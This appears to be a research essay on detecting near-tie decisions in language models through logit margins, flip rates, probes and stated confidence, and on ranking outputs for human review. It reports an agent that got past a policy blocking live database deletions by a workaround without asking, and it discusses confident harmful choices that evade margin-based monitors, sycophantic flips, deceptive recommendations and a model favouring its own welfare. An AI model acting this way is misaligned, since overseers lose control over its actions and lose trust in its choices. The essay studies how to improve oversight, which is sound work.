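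Separating two runs of the same task is harder because the topic, wording and difficulty are the same, so the only useful clues are differences in what happened during the runs. A predictor that knew each task's failure rate scored 0.945 overall and exactly 0.5 within tasks. Probes on the agents' internal states averaged about 0.51 within tasks during the first ten turns.

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) found the same drop when reconstructing a published probe that seemed to predict success on maths problems from the first four tokens. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 across problems and 0.496 within them.

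Some probes do pass. Kirin probed a small model's internal states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles, using only answers that hadn't yet stated a conclusion. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. But a language model trained on the text of those tokens did about as well, so the internal states may have added little. The result was also unclear on school maths problems and on a related model.

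A probe for near-ties needs a slightly different test if it reads the model's state before the reply begins. Every run of a prompt has the same internal state then, apart from rounding error, so the probe can't distinguish the runs and will score 0.5 within a prompt. It can still be useful if it predicts how often the outcome flips. To rule out topic as the explanation, researchers could test whether it correctly ranks different wordings of one request by how often the outcome flips, since rewording alone greatly changed the harmful rate in Angell and colleagues' example. Once the reply is under way, the runs diverge, and a probe meant to detect harmful runs should score them above safe runs of the same prompt.

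## Where confidence fails as a sign of conflict

Looking for low confidence is not a reliable way to find conflicted decisions. A model can be unsure without being torn between two strong options, and it can give the result of a close decision with near certainty. An overseer might still be drawn to confidence because a logit margin is easy to read, while probes take a lot of work to validate. Many researchers treat the margin as a measure of confidence, meaning an estimate of the probability that the model's answer is correct, and in some settings it does behave that way.

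### What confidence should look like

Neuroscientists have a theory of how confidence ought to behave, called statistical decision confidence. Suppose an image contains some amount of evidence Δ for answer A over answer B, with negative values favouring B. The observer gets only a noisy version of it:

*d* = Δ + noise

The observer chooses A if *d* is positive and B if it is negative. Confidence is the probability that this choice is correct, given *d*. If Δ is always either 1 or −1, equally often, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then

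P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|*d*|))

A *d* of 0.1 gives a confidence of 0.55, and a *d* of 1 gives 0.88. The observer can calculate confidence from *d* alone.

Nobody can observe *d* inside a language model. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested whether the logit margin behaves like it. The theory predicts four signatures:

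1. The more the evidence favours A, the more often the model chooses A.
2. The margin for A over B rises with the evidence for A over B.
3. Among images with equally strong evidence, answers with wider margins are more often correct.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, margins grow on correct answers and shrink on wrong ones.

The last prediction is the least obvious. When the evidence is strong, the observer makes a mistake only if the noise pushes *d* all the way past zero, and it rarely goes much further. With a noise level of 1, the averages are:

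| Strength of evidence | Accuracy | Average size of *d* when correct | Average size of *d* when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When plotted, the last two columns start together and spread apart, a shape researchers call the folded X. This pattern is a demanding test because a score can predict correctness fairly well, and even be well calibrated, without showing it.

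A language model has no noise of this kind, since the same image always gives almost the same logits. Kumaran and colleagues therefore made many images with equal evidence but different irrelevant details, such as the exact position of a shape. The tasks were to identify which of two patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was more angular or round.

The margins passed nearly every test. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B compared contrasts, the margin predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the true strength of the evidence. The folded X appeared in all three of this model's tasks. It also appeared in every test of three other models except Gemma 3 12B's contrast test, where the margins on wrong answers stayed flat instead of shrinking. Those three models included Gemini Flash 3, which reasons before it answers. The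 pattern also held when Qwen and Gemma 3 recalled which of two cities had more people, even though Qwen got only 61.8% of those questions right.

However, the margin was sometimes zero even when the evidence favored one answer. Qwen was biased against answering that the lower circle was larger. When the circles were equal, the fitted curve gave a 12.5% probability of Qwen choosing the lower one, and the two answers became equally likely only when the lower circle's radius was about 6% larger. A near-tie shows where the model's own decision boundary lies, which may not be where the evidence is balanced.

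### Acting on low confidence

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Qwen could use this signal. After each contrast judgement, they showed the model its answer and asked whether to pass it on to the user or abstain. They told it to abstain unless it thought the answer had a 60% chance of being correct. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. Accuracy on the rest was 99.95%, compared with 92.2% for all answers.

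This is an impressive filter, but 91.2% of the answers it withheld were also correct. Out of every 1,000 answers, the model withheld about 800 correct ones to avoid 77 mistakes. Under a literal reading of the instruction, it should have given most of those 800. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 60% wording because stricter prompts made the model withhold nearly everything and more permissive ones made it withhold almost nothing. So Qwen was good at ranking its answers by reliability but poor at applying the stated cut-off.

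Its decisions matched a simple rule of withholding the answers with the smallest margins in 91.6% of cases. Two rules that each withheld a random 87.7% of answers would match in about 78% of cases, so the agreement is only about 14 points above chance.

There is also causal evidence that models use confidence in this way. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. Adding a "high confidence" vector to the model's residual stream made it abstain less, and subtracting the vector made it abstain more. They built the vector by comparing questions where the best answer easily beat the abstain option with questions where it barely did. The vector may therefore have directly changed the model's tendency to abstain, as well as its confidence,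 although their statistical analysis suggested that the effect came mainly through confidence.

### Choices without a correct answer

The folded X disappeared in a harder task. Kumaran and colleagues asked Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 about computer-drawn scenes, for example whether two groups contained the same number of objects, and blurred the images by varying amounts. At each level of blur, correct answers still tended to have wider margins than wrong ones. But as the images became clearer, the margins on wrong answers stayed roughly flat in three of the four analyses and grew in the fourth, instead of shrinking.

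Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the theory. Blur removes information instead of favouring one answer, so nobody knows how it should affect *d*, and the theory therefore makes no definite prediction. This is fair, but it also means the theory offers little guidance outside tasks where an experimenter controls the evidence.

That limit matters for oversight because a choice between a goal and a harm may have no evidence axis at all. The closest substitute so far is the model's own ranking of goals and harms in Jaipersaud and Creager's study. Margins varied with that ranking, which resembles the second signature. Someone could also look for a folded X by plotting margins against severity, with refusals and harmful choices on separate lines, but finding one would show only that the model's choices follow its own ranking of harms. To test whether wide margins go with correct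 choices, someone must first decide which choices are correct.

People can even disagree about which evidence is relevant. Kumaran and colleagues imagine a model that has to judge which of two items it has seen more often during an experiment, but can't separate that frequency from how familiar the items already were. Its margins would look wrong by the experimenter's standard, even if they correctly reflected the evidence it had used. In a moral choice, people disagree about which considerations should count.

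A probability of 0.84 for leaking model weights therefore describes how strongly the model favours that option under one prompt, not how likely it is to be right. The margin can still help find near-ties, because a near-tie is defined by what would change the outcome, regardless of which option is right. But the success of the abstention experiment is no reason to expect that withholding low-margin choices would remove most harmful ones.

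### Stated confidence and token confidence

A model's stated confidence measures something different from its token probabilities, though asking for it is the obvious alternative when a provider hides those probabilities.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, without telling them there would be a second stage. In that stage, the models saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or abstain. Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each confidence measure, one for predicting whether the answer was correct and one for predicting whether the model would give it to the user.

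In the four models that answered without reasoning, token probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. But stated confidence was much better at predicting the model's later decision than at predicting correctness. The difference in AUROC averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, while the same difference for token probabilities was close to zero.

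That difference alone doesn't prove much. If a model abstained whenever its stated confidence fell below a threshold, stated confidence would predict abstention perfectly, no matter how well it tracked the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). So stated confidence contains something besides a noisy estimate of being right, and Kumaran calls this additional component readiness to commit.

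The internal states of Gemma 4 31B also predicted its decisions better than they predicted correctness. A probe that read the state just after the answer, before the model had seen the question about abstaining, predicted whether it would commit or abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a model's decision depends on its own state, while correctness also depends on facts that the model may not know.

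In another experiment, reported in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B more than 7,000 trivia questions, then showed the model its own answers and asked whether each was correct. It endorsed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones the model would reject (an AUROC of 0.481, where 0.5 is chance). Stated confidence scored 0.737, and a probe on the line break straight after the answer scored 0.958.

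Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person can fail to remember a name and still recognise that the name they said is wrong. Similarly, token probabilities reflect the process that produced the answer, and a separate evaluation can begin once the answer is complete. A model may therefore produce an answer with a wide margin and then reject it. This is a disagreement inside the model in a fairly ordinary sense, but the margin doesn't reveal it.

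Token probabilities lose much of their advantage over stated confidence in models that reason before answering. In Kumaran's tests of such models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons, probably because the uncertainty lies in the reasoning and not in the last token. But stated confidence still predicted the decision to commit better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 cases. An overseer should therefore be wary of relying on it, because a model that would commit to a harmful plan may well state high confidence in it.

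A model's written answer can also hide its uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model, mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### Low confidence without conflict

Ignorance is probably the most common reason for a small margin between two factual answers. If a model has learned little about either of two cities, for example, it has almost no basis for favouring one over the other, so the margin will be close to zero, as it is when an accumulator model receives two weak inputs.

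Kumaran and colleagues' abstention experiments include near-ties between answering and abstaining that reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a conflict between two aims. In the low-confidence group of questions, Gemma 3 27B gave its best answer an average probability of 0.29 and the abstain option 0.27.

Stating the relevant facts in the prompt is a good way to tell whether a near-tie comes from missing knowledge or from conflict. If a model is nearly tied on which of two places has more people, and stating both populations makes the margin wide, the model hadn't known them. When a model already knows that a message would leak secrets and that sending it would save its goal, repeating those facts should change the margin much less. However, a reminder can also widen the margin when the conflict is real, so the test can mistake conflict for missing knowledge.

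A small margin can also separate two wordings of the same act. For example, an agent about to delete a file might assign a probability of 0.48 to each of two equivalent commands and 0.04 to asking for permission. The margin between the top two tokens is zero, but deletion as a whole is 24 times as likely as asking, a log-odds of about 3.2, so the decision to delete isn't a near-tie. Entropy would be misleading too, because it counts the two commands as different outcomes.

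Sampling continuations from each command, as in Bigelow and colleagues' method, would show that both lead to the same deletion.

### Conflict behind a confident answer

The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a wide margin gives an overseer no reason to look further.

A model that reasons in writing may go back and forth for pages before it settles on an answer, but its final margin mostly reflects the text just before it, as in Bigelow and colleagues' example of the actress. Kumaran and colleagues had this problem with Gemini Flash 3, whose margins became too large to be useful once the reasoning had stated an answer. They cut the reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for the answer at that point. Accuracy was about the same as with the full reasoning, and the margins again varied from case to case.

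*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows how much the final sentence of a worked solution can affect a model's answer. The experimenters gave a model correct working for maths problems but replaced the final sentence with one that stated a wrong answer. Over 500 trials, the model gave that wrong answer 63% of the time and the correct one 28% of the time. When they deleted the final sentence instead, the model got 58% right, so it could often have worked out the answer from the steps. High confidence in the last token may therefore reflect little more than copying. Deleting the sentence that states the answer and measuring the margin again would expose this, as would resampling from an earlier point.

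A model's final answer sometimes differs from the conclusion of its reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put models under repeated pressure from a user and had a judge read only their reasoning to find the answer it reached. In one example, the user asked "Are you sure?", and the model worked through the problem again, concluded C, and then answered D. In such a case, the margin between D and the other options could be wide, which would hide the conflict. Comparing the answer with the reasoning's conclusion reveals it, but only if the model writes out its reasoning.

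Training can also turn a near-tie into a confident answer without resolving anything. Developers often train models to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For a choice between two answers, the best possible result of this training is

New margin = old margin + (difference in average reward) / β

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts at an exact tie on a dilemma that also divides the people who grade its answers. Refusing earns an average reward of 0.55 and complying earns 0.45. With β at 0.02, the new margin is 0.1/0.02, or 5, and the model refuses with a probability of 0.993. The graders were almost evenly split, but the final probability contains no trace of that.

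For questions with correct answers, researchers can partly correct such distortions by temperature scaling, dividing all the logits by one constant so that the probabilities match the model's accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues set aside 1,000 questions for this purpose. But one constant can't undo training that shifted different choices by different amounts, and researchers can't use this method on dilemmas without an agreed answer, because they can't measure the model's accuracy there.

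A better check is to reword the prompt several times and compare the average margin with how much the margin varies. If the margin averages 5 with a standard deviation of 4, and the values follow a bell curve, about one wording in ten will reverse the decision. A decision with an average margin of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would almost never reverse, although a single reading would make it look like the closer call. The deceptive recommendations in Yuan and colleagues' study could be like the first case, since they often flipped even though the models gave their recommendations probabilities above 0.9.

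### Answer thrashing

In a few cases, conflict is visible in the text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model alternates between two answers while it reasons. In the main example, from training, the model repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 but kept writing 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and suggested that a demon had possessed it. In its final response, it derived 24 correctly and then gave 48 as the answer.

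Anthropic traced the problem to a mistake in the training data. The correct answer was 24, but training had rewarded the model for answering 48. The model seems to have memorised the rewarded answer, which then competed with its own calculation. In support of this, Anthropic found an internal feature that promoted the output "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. This is close to conflict in Botvinick and colleagues' sense, because both answers had strong support from different sources. A full test would also have tracked a feature for "24" and checked whether both features were strong at the same time.

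It would be easy to read more into the published numbers than they support, because each one counts something different:

- In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic estimates that a feature representing panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. Many of those episodes showed no distress in the text, so this isn't the rate of thrashing.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview puts thrashing itself at around 0.01% of training transcripts. It was about 70% less frequent than for Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the earlier model.
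- For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic counted training episodes in which the model committed to an answer and then reversed itself at least ten times. These never exceeded 4%, while the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 10% early in its training.

The last count covers a wider range of behaviour than the Opus 4.6 example. In one Opus 5 transcript, the model switched its answer between 1/3 and 2/5 30 times on a probability problem with two defensible interpretations. At one point it put the odds at "50-50". The ambiguity of the question could explain this without any memorised answer. The transcript looks like the Opus 4.6 one, but it calls for a clearer question, whereas the Opus 4.6 transcript calls for a corrected training label.

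Wrong labels don't explain every case of thrashing either. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic also saw it on variable names in computer code, which suggests that memorised sequences of any kind can cause it. Averaged over 40 examples, internal representations of emotions such as stubbornness and outrage became more active when the model first wrote the wrong answer and less active when it recovered. These representations don't identify the competing answers, though, and they might also be active when a model is merely stuck. For instance, Opus 4.6's frustration feature was active when its work on an integral kept returning to the starting point.

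None of these measurements is a logit margin, so they don't show whether the final "48" in the triangle example was a close call or nearly certain. Resampling from just before the answer would have shown which.

Less extreme versions may be common. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) links excessively long reasoning to a conflict between a model's first intuitive answer and its later deliberation. Counting reversals is a way to look for this conflict with little compute, but it works only when the model writes its reasoning down. Anthropic saw no distressed thrashing in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, so a monitor that checked only for that would rarely find anything.

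### Harm without hesitation

The last kind of failure can occur without hidden conflict. A model may choose a harmful action by a wide margin because nothing in it favours the alternative strongly enough to make the choice close. Nyoma's naive liar, which was trained only on wrong answers, is a simple example of a model that is wrong without any sign of conflict.

A model can also represent an action as harmful without having any strong tendency to stop, so it may not hesitate. Anthropic examined Opus 5 transcripts that its monitors had already flagged, using a tool that translates the model's internal states into short descriptions. In some transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model represented an action as destructive, or as going beyond its task, at the moment it acted.

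In one case, the model tried to delete rows from a live database and a policy blocked it. Its written reasoning listed two options, a workaround and handing the job back to the user. It chose the workaround without asking. Just before it acted, the descriptions suggested that it took the user to have approved the deletion, although nobody had. If that reading is right, the false belief may have removed the reason to hesitate. (The descriptions come from a model, so they can be wrong, and these came from an early version of Opus 5.)

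To catch such an action, an overseer has to compare it with the rules or with a record of what the user approved. Varying the severity of the harm can then help explain the decision. If the margin is the same for a short delay as for a death, severity isn't affecting the decision. If the margin narrows as the harm gets worse but still favours the action, severity is having some effect, but too little.

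### Reading the measures together

Combining the margin with a flip rate and probes can separate many of these cases, but the result depends on which variations the flip rate covers. A choice that is stable across small rewordings may still shift when the context changes. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose between improvements to its own welfare and small gains in helpfulness or harmlessness, using 30 versions of each question with different wording and option order. The model departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. Yet it chose its welfare over small gains in helpfulness 83% of the time with the standard prompt and 59% of the time when the prompt left out Anthropic's welfare team.

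Pressure from a user is another kind of disturbance. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* had models judge 240 short moral stories and sampled each verdict 21 times. A user then stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently. Across ten models, the effect of this pushback was about 40 percentage points larger on stories where at least 4 of the 21 verdicts had dissented than on stories where all 21 agreed. This is good evidence that near-ties are easier to overturn. But unanimous stories were so much more numerous that they still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that the opinion moved most. (With only 21 samples, a minority rate of up to 13% could have gone unseen on a unanimous story.)

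The effect also depended on the type of pressure. The stated opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 points, while a mild challenge that named no opposite verdict raised it by only 5. A single flip rate doesn't distinguish corrections from new errors. On arithmetic questions, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without any written work.

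In the table below, the margin is the gap between the two leading tokens when the model answers. The flip rate is how often the outcome, not just the wording, changes when the model is rerun from the start with several versions of the prompt. The probe column assumes a separate probe for each tendency. Researchers have not yet validated such a pair for refusing and complying, so the explanations are hypotheses to check.

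| Margin | Flip rate | Probes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | High | Both strong | A conflict between two well-supported outcomes |
| Small | High | Both weak | Ignorance, or a request too unclear to support either outcome |
| Small | Low | One strong | A tie between two wordings of the same act |
| Large | High | Both strong | A conflict that the reasoning settles differently in different runs, or a near-tie that training has sharpened |
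| Large | High | Both weak | An arbitrary early choice that later text repeats, or a bias towards one letter or position |
| Large | Low | Both strong | A conflict that the model resolves the same way every time |
| Large | Low | Both weak | A default or memorised response |
| Large | Low | One strong | A settled decision, which could be a secure refusal or harm without hesitation |

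## Choosing which outputs a person should review

An overseer with 100,000 outputs and a handful of reviewers has to rank the outputs and decide how many to review. Any score can be used to rank them, but it is harder to tell whether the top-ranked outputs are the ones a person most needs to see.

### The reject option

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, which engineers call the reject option. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs *c*. If the most probable answer has probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the classifier should decline when

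1 − *p* > *c*

With *c* at 0.1, Chow's rule has the model decline whenever its top probability is below 0.9. When there are only two options, this happens when their logits differ by less than 2.2, so the rule flags near-ties.

The rule assumes that *p* is the probability of being right, but a model's probability of choosing an action isn't the probability that the action is acceptable. The simple version also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general version, which is to decline if even the best available decision has a higher expected loss than declining.

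Suppose a content classifier estimates that an output has probability *h* of being harmful. Releasing a harmful output has a loss of 100, blocking a harmless one has a loss of 5, and a review has a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 100*h* for releasing and 5(1 − *h*) for blocking, so review has the lowest expected loss when *h* is between 0.01 and 0.8. Releasing and blocking have equal expected losses when *h* is about 0.048, far below 0.5. An overseer who reviewed only outputs with *h* near 0.5 would release one with *h* at 0.03, even though releasing it has three times the expected loss of reviewing it.

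Most overseers have a fixed number of reviewer hours rather than a price per review. Franc and colleagues proved that the same ranking is optimal in both cases. The overseer reviews the outputs with the highest expected loss first and continues until the hours run out. Since only the order matters, the score doesn't have to be calibrated.

The outputs still have to be ranked correctly for review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* points out that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A near-tie monitor could similarly use a wider cut-off when the model narrowly chooses a harmful output than when it narrowly refuses.

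### Margin sampling and selective prediction

Active learning trains a model with few labels by choosing which examples people label. One popular method, margin sampling, picks the examples with the smallest gap in probability between the two most probable classes. A similar method picks the examples whose top probability is lowest, and *PairAudit* (2026) uses it as the baseline for directing human review.

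Both methods always rank examples in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. If one example has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another has 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, margin sampling picks the first, which is the closer near-tie, and the other method picks the second.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that active learning and review have different aims. Active learning uses human effort to improve a model, whereas a review queue uses it to stop bad answers from reaching users. A label on a fragile refusal might be very useful for training even though reviewing that refusal prevents no harm today.

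In selective prediction, a second function decides whether to accept each of a classifier's answers. Coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and selective risk is the average loss on those answers. In these terms, the filter that Kumaran and colleagues tested on Qwen's contrast judgements had 12.3% coverage and 0.05% selective risk.

*Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes a recent language-model example, an agent built for the QANTA quiz competition. Each question starts with obscure clues and ends with easy ones, and a system can answer after any clue. The agent answers only when its stated confidence reaches 0.90. The penalty for a wrong answer is half the reward for a right one, so by the paper's formula, answering has a positive expected value at any confidence above one third. But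 waiting may bring a better clue, which is a reason to set a higher threshold.

Their system topped the leaderboard, but only 72.5% of the answers it gave to these questions were correct. The 0.90 was therefore a cut-off on a ranking, not a 90% chance of being right.

### A thousand reviews for 100,000 outputs

In this invented example, a model produces 100,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful, and reviewers can check 1,000. A near-tie flag selects 1,000 outputs for review, of which 60 are harmful.

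The flag's precision is 6%, meaning that 6% of the outputs it selects are harmful. The base rate is 0.2%, so a flagged output is thirty times as likely to be harmful as a randomly chosen one. A reviewer who checked 1,000 random outputs would find two harmful ones on average.

That is a large improvement, but 140 harmful outputs still go unreviewed, so users receive 70% of the harmful outputs even if reviewers never make mistakes. Among the 99,000 outputs that nobody checks, the harmful share is 0.14%, compared with 0.20% before.

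The result depends heavily on how many harmful outputs were close decisions in the first place. Suppose the flag finds three quarters of the harmful near-ties and none of the harmful outputs that the model chose by a wide margin:

| Harmful near-ties | Confident harmful outputs | Harmful outputs found | Precision | Gain over random review | Harmful outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 40 | 120 | 12% | 60-fold | 80 |
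| 80 | 120 | 60 | 6% | 30-fold | 140 |
| 20 | 180 | 15 | 1.5% | 7.5-fold | 185 |

The flag detects near-ties equally well in the top and bottom rows. In the bottom row, it still does much better than random review, but it misses 185 of the 200 harmful outputs because most of them weren't near-ties. Nobody knows which row best describes a deployed model, and it probably varies with the kind of harm.

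### Adding the flag to a content classifier

The selection should start with a content classifier, because it uses the output's text and can detect harm whatever the margin was. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people can review 1,000 outputs. If the classifier chose all of them, reviewers would find 110 harmful outputs, 100 among its first 700 choices and 10 among the next 300. If the near-tie flag chose them instead, reviewers would find 60.

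Suppose the overseer keeps the classifier's first 700 choices and fills the other 300 places with the closest near-ties that the classifier hadn't already selected. The total rises to 120 if those near-ties include 20 harmful outputs, but falls to 105 if they include only 5. The flag's value depends on how many harmful outputs it finds that the classifier ranked too low, and an overseer can learn this only by measuring it.

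Many of the harmless outputs that the flag selects may be fragile refusals. These are worth studying, but a reviewer doesn't have to see them before the user does. They could go into a slower queue, leaving the urgent queue for outputs that the classifier also marks as suspicious or that carry out an action.

Research on content moderation offers some support for using closeness. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared two ways of choosing online comments for review. One ranked comments by *p*, the predicted probability that a comment was toxic. The other ranked them by uncertainty:

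*p*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *g*²) / 4

Here *g* is the gap between the probabilities of "toxic" and "not toxic". The score is highest when the gap is zero, so it ranks outputs in the same order as margin sampling.

At review budgets from 0.1% to 20% of comments, the combined system of classifier and moderator performed better with the uncertainty ranking than with the toxicity ranking. But the toxicity ranking improved as the budget grew, and reviews based on it eventually caught more of the classifier's mistakes per comment reviewed. The toxicity ranking overtook the uncertainty ranking on this measure at smaller budgets for news comments, about 2.5% of which were toxic, than for Wikipedia comments, nearly 10% of which were toxic.

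This result doesn't apply directly to near-ties in a language model's own choices. In Kivlichan and colleagues' system, the classifier decides about every comment that people don't review. When it correctly and confidently classifies a comment as toxic, a moderator has nothing to add. But when a language model confidently writes a harmful answer, the answer isn't flagged and reaches the user unless another check stops it. For platforms where only a moderator can remove a comment, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest testing a mixture of highly toxic and highly uncertain comments, which is close to the mixed queue above.

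### Severity and ease of repair

Two outputs with the same chance of being harmful may not deserve the same priority. Park and colleagues score each answer by

Review value = (risk × ease of repair × severity) / cost of review

One test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. With a limit of 144 reviews, ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value found almost the same number of wrong answers. But about 102 of the errors in the review-value queue could be fixed with the available evidence, compared with about 43 in the risk queue.

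The second queue also left more severe errors unreviewed, because those were often hard to repair. In one run it skipped every answer that overstated the scope of a finding. This trade-off would be bad for harmful outputs, which a reviewer can block without repairing, so severity should count for more. A 5% chance that an agent cancels an emergency dispatch deserves a review before a 50% chance that it delays a routine reply by ten minutes.

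### Why adding up evidence lost to a simple threshold

The idea of evidence accumulation suggests a more elaborate rule than a single cut-off. The 2026 paper *Calibrated Confidence Is Hard to Beat* tested this idea using GPT-4o, with no extra training, on 150 QANTA questions that people had written to be difficult for machines.

The simple rule, which was to answer once the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, earned an average of 9.84 points per question. The three accumulation rules averaged 7.41, 6.87 and 6.32. One ran a drift-diffusion process on the agreement between repeated samples, one was designed to maximise the rate of reward, and one took account of contradictions. The simple rule's 95% confidence interval didn't overlap with those of the other three.

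The paper attributes the failure to the quality of the evidence. The samples often agreed early on a plausible but wrong answer, which made the accumulated agreement poorly calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the typical gap between a score and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.142, compared with 0.051 for stated confidence.

Adding up evidence works when each new piece brings some independent information. Suppose there are two possible answers and each witness is right 70% of the time. If five independent witnesses agree, the log-odds add up to 5 × 0.847, or 4.24, and the answer is 98.6% likely to be right. If the last four are only repeating the first, it is still 70% likely. Repeated samples from one model are often more like the second case. They share the same knowledge and misconceptions, so treating their agreement as independent evidence counts one belief several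 times.

This is a clear negative result for one task, but it is weak evidence about whether flip rates can find near-ties. The quiz rules used agreement to estimate whether an answer was correct, whereas a near-tie score uses it to estimate how often the outcome would change, which repeated samples measure directly. A quiz also reveals its clues gradually, while a model deciding whether to refuse usually has the whole request from the start.

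Two lessons still apply. A model that makes the same harmful choice in every sample will show no sign of a near-tie, just as GPT-4o's samples showed none when they agreed on wrong names. And any elaborate near-tie score should outperform a simple threshold before anyone relies on it. Stated confidence may be a weaker baseline for harmful choices than it was in the quiz, because its good calibration there came from questions with known answers.

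### The nearest test so far

No published study appears to have used near-tie scores to choose outputs for real human reviewers. The closest is *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), in which three open models solved maths problems and then judged their own solutions. One score was the probability of "YES" as the judge's verdict, divided by the total probability of "YES" and "NO". The other came from a probe on the model's internal state at the same position. The study measured the share of all wrong answers that fell in the 5% of answers each score ranked as least likely to be correct.

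The probe found more errors in all six combinations of model and problem set. Three of them show how the results varied:

| Model and problem set | AUROC, probe | AUROC, judge | Errors found at 5% review, probe | Errors found at 5% review, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.879 | 0.848 | 48.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.858 | 0.873 | 40.2% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.865 | 0.696 | 10.1% | 8.0% |

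Llama got almost half of the problems in the bottom row wrong, so reviewing 5% of its answers could find at most about 10.1% of its errors. The probe came close to that limit, so almost every answer it selected must have been wrong.

In the middle row, the judge's AUROC is slightly higher, though not by a statistically clear amount, and yet the probe found many more errors. Gulati and Wunder explain how this can happen. If π is the share of answers that are wrong, then

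Average share of errors found, over all budgets = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

AUROC gives as much weight to performance at an 80% review budget as at a 5% budget, but no overseer will review 80% of outputs.

The difference can be large when harm is rare. The hypothetical near-tie flag's top 1,000 outputs included 60 of the 200 harmful ones. If the other 140 are scattered at random through the rest of the list, its AUROC is only 0.65. Suppose a second detector has 180 of the 200 spread evenly through its top 5,000 and the other 20 scattered at random below that. Its AUROC is 0.93, but its top 1,000 contains only 36 harmful outputs, so an overseer who can review 1,000 outputs should prefer the near-tie flag despite its lower AUROC.

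The study differs from a test of near-ties in several ways. Its queue starts with the answers that have the lowest probability of "YES", so an answer that the judge rejects with 98% probability comes near the front. A near-tie queue would put that answer near the back. The errors were in maths, and the study used automatic comparison with the correct answers in place of human reviewers.

The probe's advantage also mostly disappeared when Gulati and Wunder trained it on one set of problems and tested it on the other. Its AUROC fell in all six cases, and the judge's own score had a higher AUROC in five. The two sets also differed in number format and in the limit on answer length, so the change of problems may not be the only cause of the drop.

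*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) allocates 2,222 reviews to 26,710 automated judgements in different ways, one of which ranks the judgements by margin. These margins are gaps between scores on a grading rubric, so the ranking doesn't test logit margins or flip rates.

### How to test a near-tie queue

A convincing test would need these steps:

1. **Collect held-out harmful cases.** They should come from the prompts and answer formats that the model meets in use, and nobody should have used them to design the score. People who can't see the score should label them. The set must include harmful outputs with wide margins, or the test will hide the flag's main weakness.
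2. **Fix the scores and the budget in advance.** If reviewers can check 1% of outputs, the main result should be the number of harmful outputs found at 1%.
3. **Give every method the same number of reviews.** The comparison should include random review, low confidence, a text classifier, the near-tie score, and a mixture of the last two.
4. **Check a random sample of what no method selected.** Otherwise there is no estimate of how much harm they all missed.
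5. **Repeat the test with real reviewers,** and again after any change to the model or its prompts.

With two options, a confidence baseline that ranks outputs by lowest token probability can't be usefully compared with the near-tie score, because it gives the same order as ranking by smallest margin. Stated confidence, or a separate judgement of the finished output, would be a real alternative.

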